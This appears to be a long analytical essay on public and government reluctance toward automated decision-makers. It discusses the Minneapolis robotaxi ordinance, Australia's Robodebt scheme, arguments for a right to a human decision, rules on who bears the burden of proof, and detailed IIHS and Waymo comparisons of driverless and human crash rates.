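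MinneapoliMedia's *Minneapolis Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives* (2026) reported that in June several council members appeared with labor organizations and rideshare drivers to announce that they would write their own ordinance. Four members sponsored the text, which followed in September. It required each company to get a city license and each monitor to have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Rogelberg wrote that no other US city had proposed such a measure, but the Boston councilors' draft of October 2025 had also called for a human operator on board. The Minneapolis policy's name, "Workers Drive Minneapolis", strongly suggests that its main purpose was to protect drivers' jobs.

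Supporters made the case about jobs in terms of families and neighborhoods. Osman said that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". In St. Paul, council member Hwa Jeong Kim cited an estimate that rideshare drivers generate $561 million in economic output across the state, MPR News reported. That figure covers the whole occupation. The loss would depend on how many rides Waymo took, and should be weighed against what passengers gained. Goldman Sachs has projected that robotaxis will make up about 8 percent of the US rideshare market by 2030. That share could badly hurt some drivers, and a city where Waymo concentrated its cars might lose more, but human drivers would still do most of the work for the rest of the decade.

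The safety argument relied on events elsewhere. Wonsley mentioned Waymo cars that had caused traffic jams, got in the way of first responders and passed stopped school buses. In San Francisco, the cars blocked streets during a power outage that put the traffic lights out, and the company had to suspend service temporarily. A low crash rate doesn't resolve these complaints, and they are the best safety argument for a monitor, because a person with a steering wheel can move a stalled car out of a fire engine's path. But a company might do this more cheaply with remote staff or a nearby crew, and the reported debate did not include a comparison of these options with a monitor in every car.

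Finally, supporters said that the ordinance would give the city time to develop fuller rules, and Wonsley called it a "very basic protection" in the meantime. But it would have protected nobody during the year set aside for study, and after that it would have required the monitors unless the council voted otherwise.

The council's Committee of the Whole, on which all members sit, approved the ordinance 7–4 on September 29, with two members absent. The full council passed it 7–6 two days later. Frey vetoed it, arguing that requiring a driver in a driverless car makes no sense, according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026). Waymo's own cars had people behind the wheel in Minneapolis at the time, which weakens this commonsense argument. A driver in an automated car makes sense while someone still doubts that the car is ready, and the council and the company disagreed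 about when that doubt should end. Frey's better argument was that the ordinance would act as "bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us", meaning that legislators might respond by taking away the city's power to regulate the cars at all.

The override attempt on October 15 fell two votes short, with seven members for it and five against, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. *Minneapolis City Council votes on MPD overtime, driverless cars, mayor subpoena power* (Pofahl, 2026) described it as one of three votes that day in a growing clash between the council and the mayor. Wonsley promised to try again.

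### Gut reaction, bargaining or reasoned choice

The Minneapolis ordinance does not look like a gut reaction to machines. We would expect such a reaction to follow a frightening event, lead to a quick vote, and produce arguments mainly about danger. In the reported accounts, no robotaxi had hurt anyone in Minneapolis, more than ten months passed between the first tests and the vote, and the sponsors, Osman and Wonsley, talked about jobs from the beginning. Incidents in other cities gave them useful examples, but they had taken their positions on other grounds.

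Bargaining between interests explains more. The drivers had organized long before Waymo arrived. In 2023 Wonsley, Osman and Jason Chavez promoted an ordinance to raise drivers' pay. In their statement *Fair Drives, Safe Rides Policy*, they said it was "written in partnership with drivers". The council passed it 7–5 and Frey vetoed it, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes rideshare bill* (2023). The state later stepped in and set drivers' pay at rates similar to those Frey had first proposed, according to Axios' *How the Minneapolis City Council voted* (2025), so the mayor's warning about pre-emption had a precedent. Much the same alliance fought Frey over both drivers' pay and robotaxis, although the pay dispute didn't involve a machine. The robotaxi ordinance also got seven votes on each of three occasions, which suggests that few members were still making up their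 minds.

Interests also explain why the people who might gain from robotaxis had less influence. Drivers who could lose their livelihoods have a strong reason to attend a hearing, while passengers who might save a few dollars or a few minutes have little. The people whose lives a safer car would save can't speak up for it, because nobody knows in advance who they are. Blind residents were an exception, because they stood to gain a great deal and knew it. Waymo had the money and the motive to speak for the other beneficiaries, but that motive gave council members reason to discount what it told them.

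The sponsors had a legitimate goal in protecting several thousand workers from a sudden loss of income, and Wonsley's comparison with Uber and Lyft drew on the city's own experience of regulating an industry too late. Their reasoning was weakest in explaining why this rule was the right way to reach that goal. Wonsley said that automation had a "demonstrated track record" of displacing workers, but the public debate included no estimate of how many Minneapolis drivers would lose work, or how soon. It also included no comparison of the monitor requirement with other ways of helping drivers, such as a fee on each driverless ride to support those who lost income, or a limit on the number of cars. If Waymo stayed away because of the rule, the ordinance would create no jobs for monitors and would protect drivers by keeping out a competitor. A council may choose to do that, but then it should compare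 the benefit to drivers with the harm to everyone else.

The Minneapolis case supports only part of Woods's diagnosis. The decision fell short of a deliberate policy, as Woods would predict, but intuition about machines doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Correcting council members' beliefs about crash rates would probably have changed few votes.

New York's experience also looks like bargaining. According to Rogelberg, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to expand automated vehicles beyond New York City in February 2026, while drivers' unions were campaigning to contain the robotaxi fleets. The unions' opposition does not prove that they caused the withdrawal. A withdrawn proposal leaves the public less to examine than a defeated one, because no legislator has to cast or explain a vote.

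San Diego comes closer to the pattern that Kuran and Sunstein describe. On September 14, 2026, its city council called for more safeguards after months of headlines about driverless taxis that had impeded first responders in emergencies (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). But the headlines described a real problem, and asking for safeguards is milder than banning the cars. The council could do little more than ask, because state agencies, not cities, license robotaxis in California.

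### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when officials are too eager to hand a decision to a machine. From 2015 the government used a simple calculation to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much in welfare, and from 2016 an online system largely automated the process. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated Robodebt as head of a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

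Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed what employers had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The person would seem to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in all.

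Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their incomes aren't steady. Officers had previously used averages in some cases, but they had usually asked employers for payroll records when they found a discrepancy. Under Robodebt the department largely stopped asking employers and instead asked recipients to explain the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If recipients didn't reply or couldn't find the records, the department could treat the average as their income and demand repayment.

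The commission found that officials had known of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Early in 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not include this warning. The commission concluded that Morrison had failed to ask why the advice had changed and had thereby allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding.

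Officials then missed or resisted several chances to stop. Recipients began complaining publicly around the end of 2016. The commission found that the departments misled the national ombudsman, who investigated in 2017. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against debts based on averaging, but the government did not appeal to a level where a ruling would have set a public precedent. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

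By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to the 2021 Federal Court judgment approving a class action settlement. The commission heard from people driven into debt and despair by the demands, and from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives. It found that the scheme had cost the government more than it saved.

The ministers behind Robodebt wanted savings and believed that many welfare recipients were cheating. The scheme needed no advanced technology, and there is little sign that the software dazzled them. Morrison had promised early in 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the commission criticized politicians of both main parties for encouraging hostility toward people on welfare. An official who already suspects widespread cheating may take a long list of discrepancies as confirmation, without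 asking how many honest people the same calculation would put on the list. Officials could have found out before sending any letters by running the averages on a few hundred past cases with full payroll records and counting the false debts.

The two cases also differ in who stood to lose. Minneapolis drivers knew that robotaxis threatened their work, and they had an organization and allies on the council before any paying passenger had taken a ride. Welfare recipients learned about Robodebt one by one, when a letter arrived, and many assumed that the mistake was their own. Officials had little to fear from harm done in private to people whom much of the public distrusted. Because officials have reason to avoid harm that voters will notice and blame them for, they are more likely to rashly reject robotaxis and to rashly adopt programs that check welfare claims.

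### Putting the human rate in the news

A single event can shape opinion, so Woods suggests that journalists who report a self-driving car crash also give the rate at which human drivers crash. Readers could then make the comparison while the event was fresh. Kuran and Sunstein proposed something similar in 1999, a public source of scientific information about risks that people could consult instead of relying on whatever everyone was talking about.

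The idea has some indirect support. In the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, the average bias against machines was about half as large in studies that presented the machine as the better performer. But those studies differed in other ways, and most had no vivid accident to distract participants.

In *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann gave people different versions of an article about carjacking. Readers whose version featured victims who had been killed overestimated how often carjackings are fatal more than other readers did, and general statistics in the article did little to correct this. A sentence about human crash rates at the end of a story about a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car may have just as little effect.

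The wording probably matters too. The Minnesota Star Tribune's first report on the council's opposition did compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Citing Waymo's own numbers, it said the cars had been involved in 304 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Without the total number of crashes or the distance, a reader can't tell whether 304 is a small improvement or a huge one. "Four crashes where human drivers would have had twenty" is easier to grasp, if those are the figures.

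A better test would give randomly chosen readers the same crash story with or without the crash rate for human drivers, then ask them some weeks later how they would vote on a robotaxi rule. Until there is good evidence of that kind, the rate is worth including mainly because it makes the story more accurate, and editors can add it with almost no effort.

It would have made little difference to the argument over jobs in Minneapolis, and it could not have prevented Robodebt. A reporter comparing the system's error rate with that of the officers it replaced would have needed measurements of both, and the government had sent out the letters without making them.

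## When reluctance is a good reason, and who should have to prove the case

Some people would object to a machine even if they knew it made fewer mistakes than the person it would replace. Woods accepts that they may have good reasons, since a machine can do most of its harm to people whom society already treats badly, and it can give its owner too much power. Woods is less sympathetic to a third objection, that some decisions belong to humans by right.

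### Unequal harm and private power

Suppose human drivers kill 40 people a year in a city, 10 of them in its poorest district. Driverless cars would kill 25, but 15 of them in that district. Woods thinks policymakers could reasonably reject the cars in a case like this, because subtracting the harms from the benefits ignores who bears the harms. Woods also thinks that people exploited by earlier experimenters have reason to be wary of new ones. In the Tuskegee study, for example, US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease.

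The usual reply is that human deciders are biased too. Woods cites a study that found significant racial bias in judges' bail decisions, and suggests that people who have suffered from such bias might prefer a machine. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, adds that returning to people who make more mistakes can reproduce the same unequal pattern of errors, with more errors overall. These replies are sound for many bail programs, but they don't apply to the district in the example, where residents are safer with human drivers. A city needs figures for each group to know which situation it is in. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly that a machine isn't an improvement just because humans are flawed, since decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations.

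Reluctance can also hurt the people with the best reasons for it. Residents of Flint, Michigan, had good reason to distrust officials after lead got into their drinking water. Huq reports that in 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective pipes. With the human method that replaced it, crews dug up far more sound pipes for every defective one they found.

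The objection about power can apply even to an algorithm that makes people better off in the short term. Woods considers it "entirely reasonable" to resist such an algorithm if people come to depend on it and its owner becomes too powerful to hold to account. A robotaxi company with a good safety record might still charge low fares until most human drivers had left the business, then raise them.

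Huq shares the worry, because machine learning needs large amounts of data and computing power, which governments and big companies already have. But Huq doubts that an individual right to refuse the machine would help much. Privacy laws that rely on consent have had disappointing results, partly because people give up their data for small rewards. Huq would rather break up concentrations of power or share the gains. A city can't break up Alphabet, though, so refusing a license or limiting the number of cars may be the strongest tool it has.

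### The right to a human decision

Many governments have recognized some form of right to a human decision. France restricted purely automated decisions about people's conduct in 1978. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation now lets people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, with some exceptions. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Yuval Shany (2023) reports that China and several US states have passed their own versions, and argues that the right is becoming a human right under international law. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes three forms: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide from the start, and a legal rule that excludes machines from some decisions altogether.

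Huq examines four possible grounds for the right and doubts them all. Accuracy is a weak ground because machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do.

A more promising reason for reluctance is that people want to take part in decisions about themselves and give their side. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq argues that one corrected mistake is poor evidence about a whole system, because reviewers who correct some of a machine's errors also add their own. A human hearing is not always more dignified, either. Someone applying for welfare may prefer a computer program to a powerful stranger who judges them in a few minutes and dislikes them.

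Huq was writing about tools that classify people from a fixed set of facts. A current language model can read an applicant's letter of explanation, so people no longer need a human official just to take in facts that nobody planned for, though it may not give those facts proper weight.

Another possible ground for reluctance is that the state should judge people on their own conduct and not by statistics about people like them. Huq distinguishes here between prediction and blame. If a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time, someone in another room can sensibly bet that it is blue now, but only someone looking at it would notice if it weren't. Statistics can likewise support a forecast, but they are a worse basis for holding people responsible, because they count against people regardless of what they did.

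Under this distinction, a bail program is acceptable because it makes forecasts, but Robodebt is not. Its averages could be the same for someone who worked all year and hid it as for someone who stopped work halfway through the year and reported that truthfully.

The last ground Huq considers is that human decisions may benefit society, for example by leaving room for the law to develop. Huq thinks governments can usually get such benefits in other ways, and that they don't justify an individual right to a human decision. Huq still wouldn't use machines where data are lacking or the question is a moral one. Where machines are suitable, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one based on sound data that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

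The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment for a reason they think would hold even if machines became "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense". In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019), they argue that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbor could one day be a defendant, but a program couldn't. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), they add that role reversal makes mercy possible and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.

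Huq had already argued that nobody has a right to mercy, because it is discretionary. But a defendant with no right to mercy might still have a right to a judge who is capable of it. A better objection is that role reversal may matter only because it makes judges careful and humane, and a well-designed machine might achieve the same result in another way. Defenders of role reversal would then have to argue that it is valuable in itself, as part of what it means for citizens to govern themselves. Huq finds a similar claim about personal participation unconvincing, but admits in a footnote to having no complete answer to it. The claim about role reversal is more persuasive for jurors, who come from the general public, than for bail judges, few of whom will ever need bail.

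Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decision may fade as people get used to machines. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) raises the possibility that the public will eventually call for machines to decide. That may happen, but a government has to justify its decisions to the people living under them now.

Even a well-founded right can fail in practice. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right to a human decision has failed on all counts, from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity, and calls for other legal ways to strengthen people's agency.

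### Machines that decide to kill

Under Woods's comparative standard, a machine should take over whenever it does better than a person. The hardest test of that standard is the view that no machine should decide to kill. Woods treats the campaign against "killer robots" as an example of robophobia, because autonomous weapons could reduce grave human errors.

Part of the case against autonomous weapons also rests on comparing them with human-operated ones. Huq points out that automation makes force cheaper to use, so governments may use it more. Suppose drones with human operators kill ten civilians in every 100 strikes, and autonomous drones kill five. If the army carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 10 to 15. Woods's standard can account for this if the comparison covers the whole campaign, not just the average strike.

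But suppose the number of strikes stayed the same and the autonomous drones halved civilian deaths. Some people would still object that a machine can't understand what it means to take a life, and that nobody would have taken responsibility for the choice. Woods's standard leaves no room for this objection, because Woods says it implicitly rejects "deontological claims", which hold that an act can be wrong even if it has the best results. That doesn't refute such claims, and some courts accept them. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, ruling that the state may not treat people as mere objects. The decision shows that a legal system can refuse to settle matters of life and death by counting lives alone. It doesn't show that a human must make every decision to kill, since humans would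 have given the order to shoot.

People who want a ban for this reason have to accept that, in the example, five more civilians would die in every 100 strikes so that a person could make the decision. A legislature may think the principle justifies those deaths, but it should say so openly, because it owes the civilians who would die consideration too.

### Mistakes about risk or judgments of value

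When officials and the public disagree about a machine, officials may assume that the public has the facts wrong. Legal scholars argued over a broader version of this assumption in 2005 and 2006. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that people often fear small risks and neglect large ones. Dan Kahan, a psychologist and legal scholar who was one of Sunstein's critics, summarized the book on the Cultural Cognition Project's website (2016). By his account, Sunstein blamed this on the public's reliance on System 1 and wanted to move as much power as possible to politically insulated expert agencies, whose staff would use System 2.

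Kahan, Slovic, Braman and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society. For example, someone who distrusts large companies may see robotaxis as dangerous, while someone who admires inventors may see them as safe. On this view, fears that look irrational often express values, and experts who use cost-benefit analysis to correct those fears also separate the law from those values.

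Sunstein (2006) answered in *Misfearing* that culture works through faulty reasoning and is not an alternative to it. People pick up fears from those around them, and a fear spread this way can still be groundless. Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing people's beliefs about risk as a failure of reasoning.

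Sunstein is right that values can't change the facts, such as whether robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers. But Kahan and colleagues are also right that experts have no special authority over whether drivers' livelihoods matter more than cheaper rides. In practice, questions of fact and value are hard to separate, and experts mix them too, because someone has to decide which harms to count.

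Kahan and colleagues did see one advantage in Sunstein's approach. Technical analysis can spare a country a divisive fight over whose way of life the law endorses. Kahan suggested on the blog Balkinization (2005) that this might be the best defense of Sunstein's book. But the people who lose may never hear the real reason and so can't challenge it.

### Who pays for a preference

People's values don't entitle them to impose any burden they like on others. Woods distinguishes preferences that mainly burden the chooser from those that burden other people. A patient who picks a human surgeon, knowing that the robot has better results, bears most of the extra risk. Someone who insists on driving when a self-driving car would be safer also endangers everyone else on the road. Woods would let the patient choose, but sees a much weaker case for giving the driver the same freedom.

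Few choices are entirely private. Woods notes that other members of the patient's insurance plan may share the cost, and that parents who prefer a human doctor may choose one for their children too. Woods even questions whether people in court should be free to choose a human lawyer over a faster and fairer machine, since slow trials burden everyone. Taken that far, the argument would count against almost every private choice, because nearly everything people do burdens someone else. A more useful test is how large the burden is and whether the people who bear it have agreed to it. An insurer can charge the patient for the extra cost of a human doctor, but a driver who kills a pedestrian can't compensate the victim.

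Preferences for machines can harm other people just as much. The Australian government chose an automated calculation, and welfare recipients bore the harm. Officials who vote on a transfer of control are always choosing for others, so their own comfort with a person or a machine shouldn't count for much.

### Would the objection survive the facts?

One way to sort objections is to ask whether people would still hold them if they had full information about how the machine and the human perform, including whom each harms.

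Most of YouGov's respondents believed that an average driver is safer than a driverless car. If an independent body showed them that robotaxis injured fewer people on the same streets in the same weather, they would have to give up that belief. They might still oppose robotaxis because of drivers' jobs, but they would have to defend that reason separately.

By contrast, further evidence of a machine's accuracy can't refute the argument that only someone who could stand trial should judge a defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who make this argument, already grant that the machine might be better by every practical measure.

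The same complaint can rest on either kind of reason. A Flint resident who wanted crews to replace as many bad pipes as possible should have dropped any objection to the tool after seeing the hit rates. But a resident could reasonably have kept objecting if they thought the city, after what it had done, owed every street an inspection.

An objection can be a bad one even when the person making it knows the facts. A passenger who refuses to ride with drivers of a particular race may know all about their safety records. Fear can also persist after evidence that should have ended it, as Sunstein would point out. People who keep an objection should therefore be able to say what principle it rests on and what they would accept to uphold it, such as how many more injuries or how many more people in jail awaiting trial.

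The test also assumes full information, which nobody has about a new machine. Governments therefore need a rule for who decides while the evidence is incomplete.

### Three rules for the burden of proof

Woods observes that people currently keep most jobs until someone makes a successful case for a machine. This protects the public from untested machines, but nobody has to show how well the humans are doing, so bad human deciders can stay in place for years while everyone waits for better evidence about the machines.

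Woods suggests switching the default, so that the machine gets the job unless someone makes the case for a human. A licensing office might issue taxi permits to robot drivers automatically and require human drivers to apply for a special license. Courts might use bail algorithms unless there was a compelling due process argument against them. Woods hopes this would force people to defend human decision-makers on their merits.

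Woods's evidence for the power of defaults also counts against the proposal. Woods points to organ donation, where far more people donate if they are registered automatically and can opt out. But many people probably stay with a default because they never get around to thinking about it. Switching the default could therefore lead people to accept machines with as little thought as they now give to keeping humans. It would also shift the burden of proof to people who are badly placed to meet it, such as defendants, who can't test a bail program. Robodebt put a similar burden on individual welfare recipients.

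The precautionary principle is a third rule. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Applied to machines, the principle would keep humans in control wherever a mistake could be serious or irreversible, even if nobody had proved the machine dangerous.

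Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* that a strict precautionary principle would forbid every option, because there are risks on all sides. Woods similarly argues that parents who refuse the measles vaccine to avoid a small risk expose their own child and others to a larger one. Likewise, a city that bans robotaxis as a precaution keeps the risk from human drivers. Precaution is more useful when one option's worst case is much worse than the others'. For instance, a software fault shared by every weapon in an arsenal could do more damage than any one soldier's mistake.

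Bail is a case where the three rules lead to different outcomes. Imagine a county whose judges see 1,000 defendants a month. They jail 300 until trial and release 700, of whom 105 miss court or commit another crime. A company offers a program that would decide in the judges' place. Suppose the county treats wrongful jailing as the grave harm under the precautionary rule, because people held for weeks can lose their jobs and homes and never get the time back.

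| Evidence | Human default | Machine default | Precaution against wrongful jailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results elsewhere, no local test | Judges decide | Program decides | Judges decide |
| A short local trial in which the program jails 240, with no increase in missed court dates or new crimes | Program decides | Program decides | Program can release people, but only judges can jail them |
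| A local trial in which the program does worse | Judges decide | Judges decide, if someone presents the results | Judges decide |

Switching the default matters most when there has been no local test. The program would then start jailing people because nobody had produced evidence against it, and the company would have little reason to look for any. Woods might let the program decide even after a bad trial, if it was very likely to outperform the judges soon.

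The precautionary rule changes the outcome after the short trial, when the program looks better but might still have rare, serious faults. That result depends on which harm the county fears most. A released defendant may kill someone, which is even less reversible than weeks in jail. If the county feared that more, the same rule would let the program jail people without a judge but require a judge to approve each release. Officials therefore have to rank the harms before they can apply the rule.

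None of the three rules settles the objection based on role reversal. Under the human default, judges keep the task only until the program proves better, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would lose once the county accepted the trial results. Under Woods's rule, people can make a case for humans, but Woods expects them to show that humans are "more effective, fairer, or safer". Whichever default a county chooses, it also has to decide whether a reason of principle can count as a case for humans.

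For decisions as serious as bail, the human default is the safest of the three starting points, as long as the county doesn't use it to avoid collecting evidence. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, would put the burden of proof on the agencies that want to adopt them. But whoever holds the relevant records should have to produce them, whether that is a robotaxi company with crash data or a court with years of its judges' bail decisions. A government could require both sides' figures by a fixed date and commit to deciding then, so that missing data on human performance wouldn't delay a safer machine indefinitely.

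## Comparing a machine with the person it would replace

Performance figures for a machine and for people can be compared only if they measure the same thing. The human baseline is how well the people a machine would replace do the same task in the same conditions. For most public decisions, nobody has measured it. Driving is an exception, because police have recorded crashes for decades and highway agencies estimate how far people drive.

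### Building a fair comparison

A fair comparison first requires that the machine and the person do the same task. Waymo's driverless cars kept off freeways from 2021 to 2024, so a comparison for those years should leave out human drivers' freeway crashes and miles. It should also use the same cities, and ideally the same streets, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Weather matters too, and Waymo notes on its safety data page that none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow, so the figures don't show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis January.

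The comparison also has to use the same threshold for counting a crash for robotaxis and human drivers. Until 2025, federal rules made robotaxi companies report even very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it causes an injury or damage above a set amount, often $1,000. They leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US auto insurers fund.

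Comparisons of crash counts also need to account for exposure, usually measured in miles driven. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes serious enough to report to the police in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but they drove 9 million miles in the first year and 40 million in the second, so the rate per mile fell by about a third.

A fair comparison of crash rates per mile counts the vehicles involved in crashes, for both robotaxis and human drivers. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that is in one crash every 100 miles is as safe as these drivers, but anyone who compares it with the figure of one per 200 miles will think it twice as dangerous.

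The comparison also depends on which drivers the baseline includes. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions the option of comparing self-driving cars only with unimpaired drivers, which sets a higher bar than the average of all drivers, including drunk ones. The average is the right baseline if robotaxis replace a typical mix of a city's traffic. In Minneapolis, though, they would mostly have replaced Uber and Lyft drivers, who may well be safer than average. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for such drivers across a wide range of outcomes, so nobody could have given the council a comparison with them.

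Finally, a comparison needs separate figures for people outside the car. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that automated cars could reduce total deaths but still kill more cyclists.

### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison that IIHS researchers published in July 2026, follows most of these steps. It starts with the crash reports that companies running highly automated cars sent to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies often filed several reports on one crash, so the 1,692 records covered 977 incidents. The researchers excluded 241 of these incidents, mostly because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the incident did not count as a crash.

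They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

To calculate the human crash rate, the researchers divided about 900,000 crash involvements in police records from the same urban areas by official estimates of the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars had 1.28, a rate 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75 percent).

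| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
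| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo had too few crashes in Austin to show whether it crashes more or less often than human drivers. It had two, and people driving the same distance would have had 1.9 at the local human rate. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate.

The human crash rate in San Francisco looks low, likely in part because police records for the region miss many minor crashes. More than half of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with less than a third in Phoenix. If minor human crashes are missing, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 percent lower than the human rate, similar to its result elsewhere.

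Waymo also didn't drive mostly in the safer cities, which could have made the combined figure misleading. Applying each city's human crash rate to the miles Waymo drove there gives about 192 expected crashes, so Waymo's 64 is still about a third of the expected number.

The judgment about what a reasonable person would report matters much more. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents. Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, more than 80 percent above the human rate, if the researchers had counted all 372, and 88 percent below the human rate if they had counted only the 25 they felt sure of. Teoh and colleagues included the 39 doubtful ones to avoid favoring the machine. They also checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the reports, which they found in 68 percent of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42 percent of those marked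 "maybe" and 16 percent of those marked "no". This is reasonable support for the method, though other readers might have drawn the line elsewhere.

The comparison is still imperfect. The human figures cover whole urban areas, including Oakland in San Francisco's case, while Waymo served only part of each. The researchers couldn't adjust for time of day. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody in them, which helps explain why the rate of injury crashes was as much as 81 percent lower. Waymo is also the only source for the mileage, though it would have had to overstate the figure threefold to produce this result with cars no safer than human drivers.

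Teoh and colleagues also concluded that federal data are not good enough to monitor robotaxis. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes serious enough to report, nearly all of them in 2023, the year it pulled them off the road. Cruise published no comparable mileage, so the researchers could not say whether 41 was a lot. They also had to work from partly redacted descriptions, and they call their method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want the government to require monthly mileage for each location, mark one main record for each crash, and use the same injury scale as the police. A 2025 change has already brought the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers.

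### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a newer and larger comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By its count, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or a death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo's cars also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened. This measure is a useful check because Waymo's airbags open even when the car is empty, so trips without passengers don't improve the result.

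The extra miles settle some questions that the IIHS data left open. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than that of human drivers, but they had only three such crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high. In Waymo's newer data, nine crashes injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from the baseline. In Austin, after 21 million miles, injury crashes were 84 percent below the baseline.

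However, Waymo, which sells the rides, also chose the baseline, and the choice makes a big difference. For the San Francisco area, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are sensible in principle, but the first applies a national estimate to cities where the true share may differ, as Waymo admits, and the second relies on a model of how risk varies across a city.

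Waymo's own rate in the area, 0.67, is 90 percent below its baseline and 47 percent below the IIHS one. The second comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because the 0.67 includes all alleged injuries, while the IIHS baseline includes only those that police recorded. Waymo's cars have a lower rate than either baseline, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

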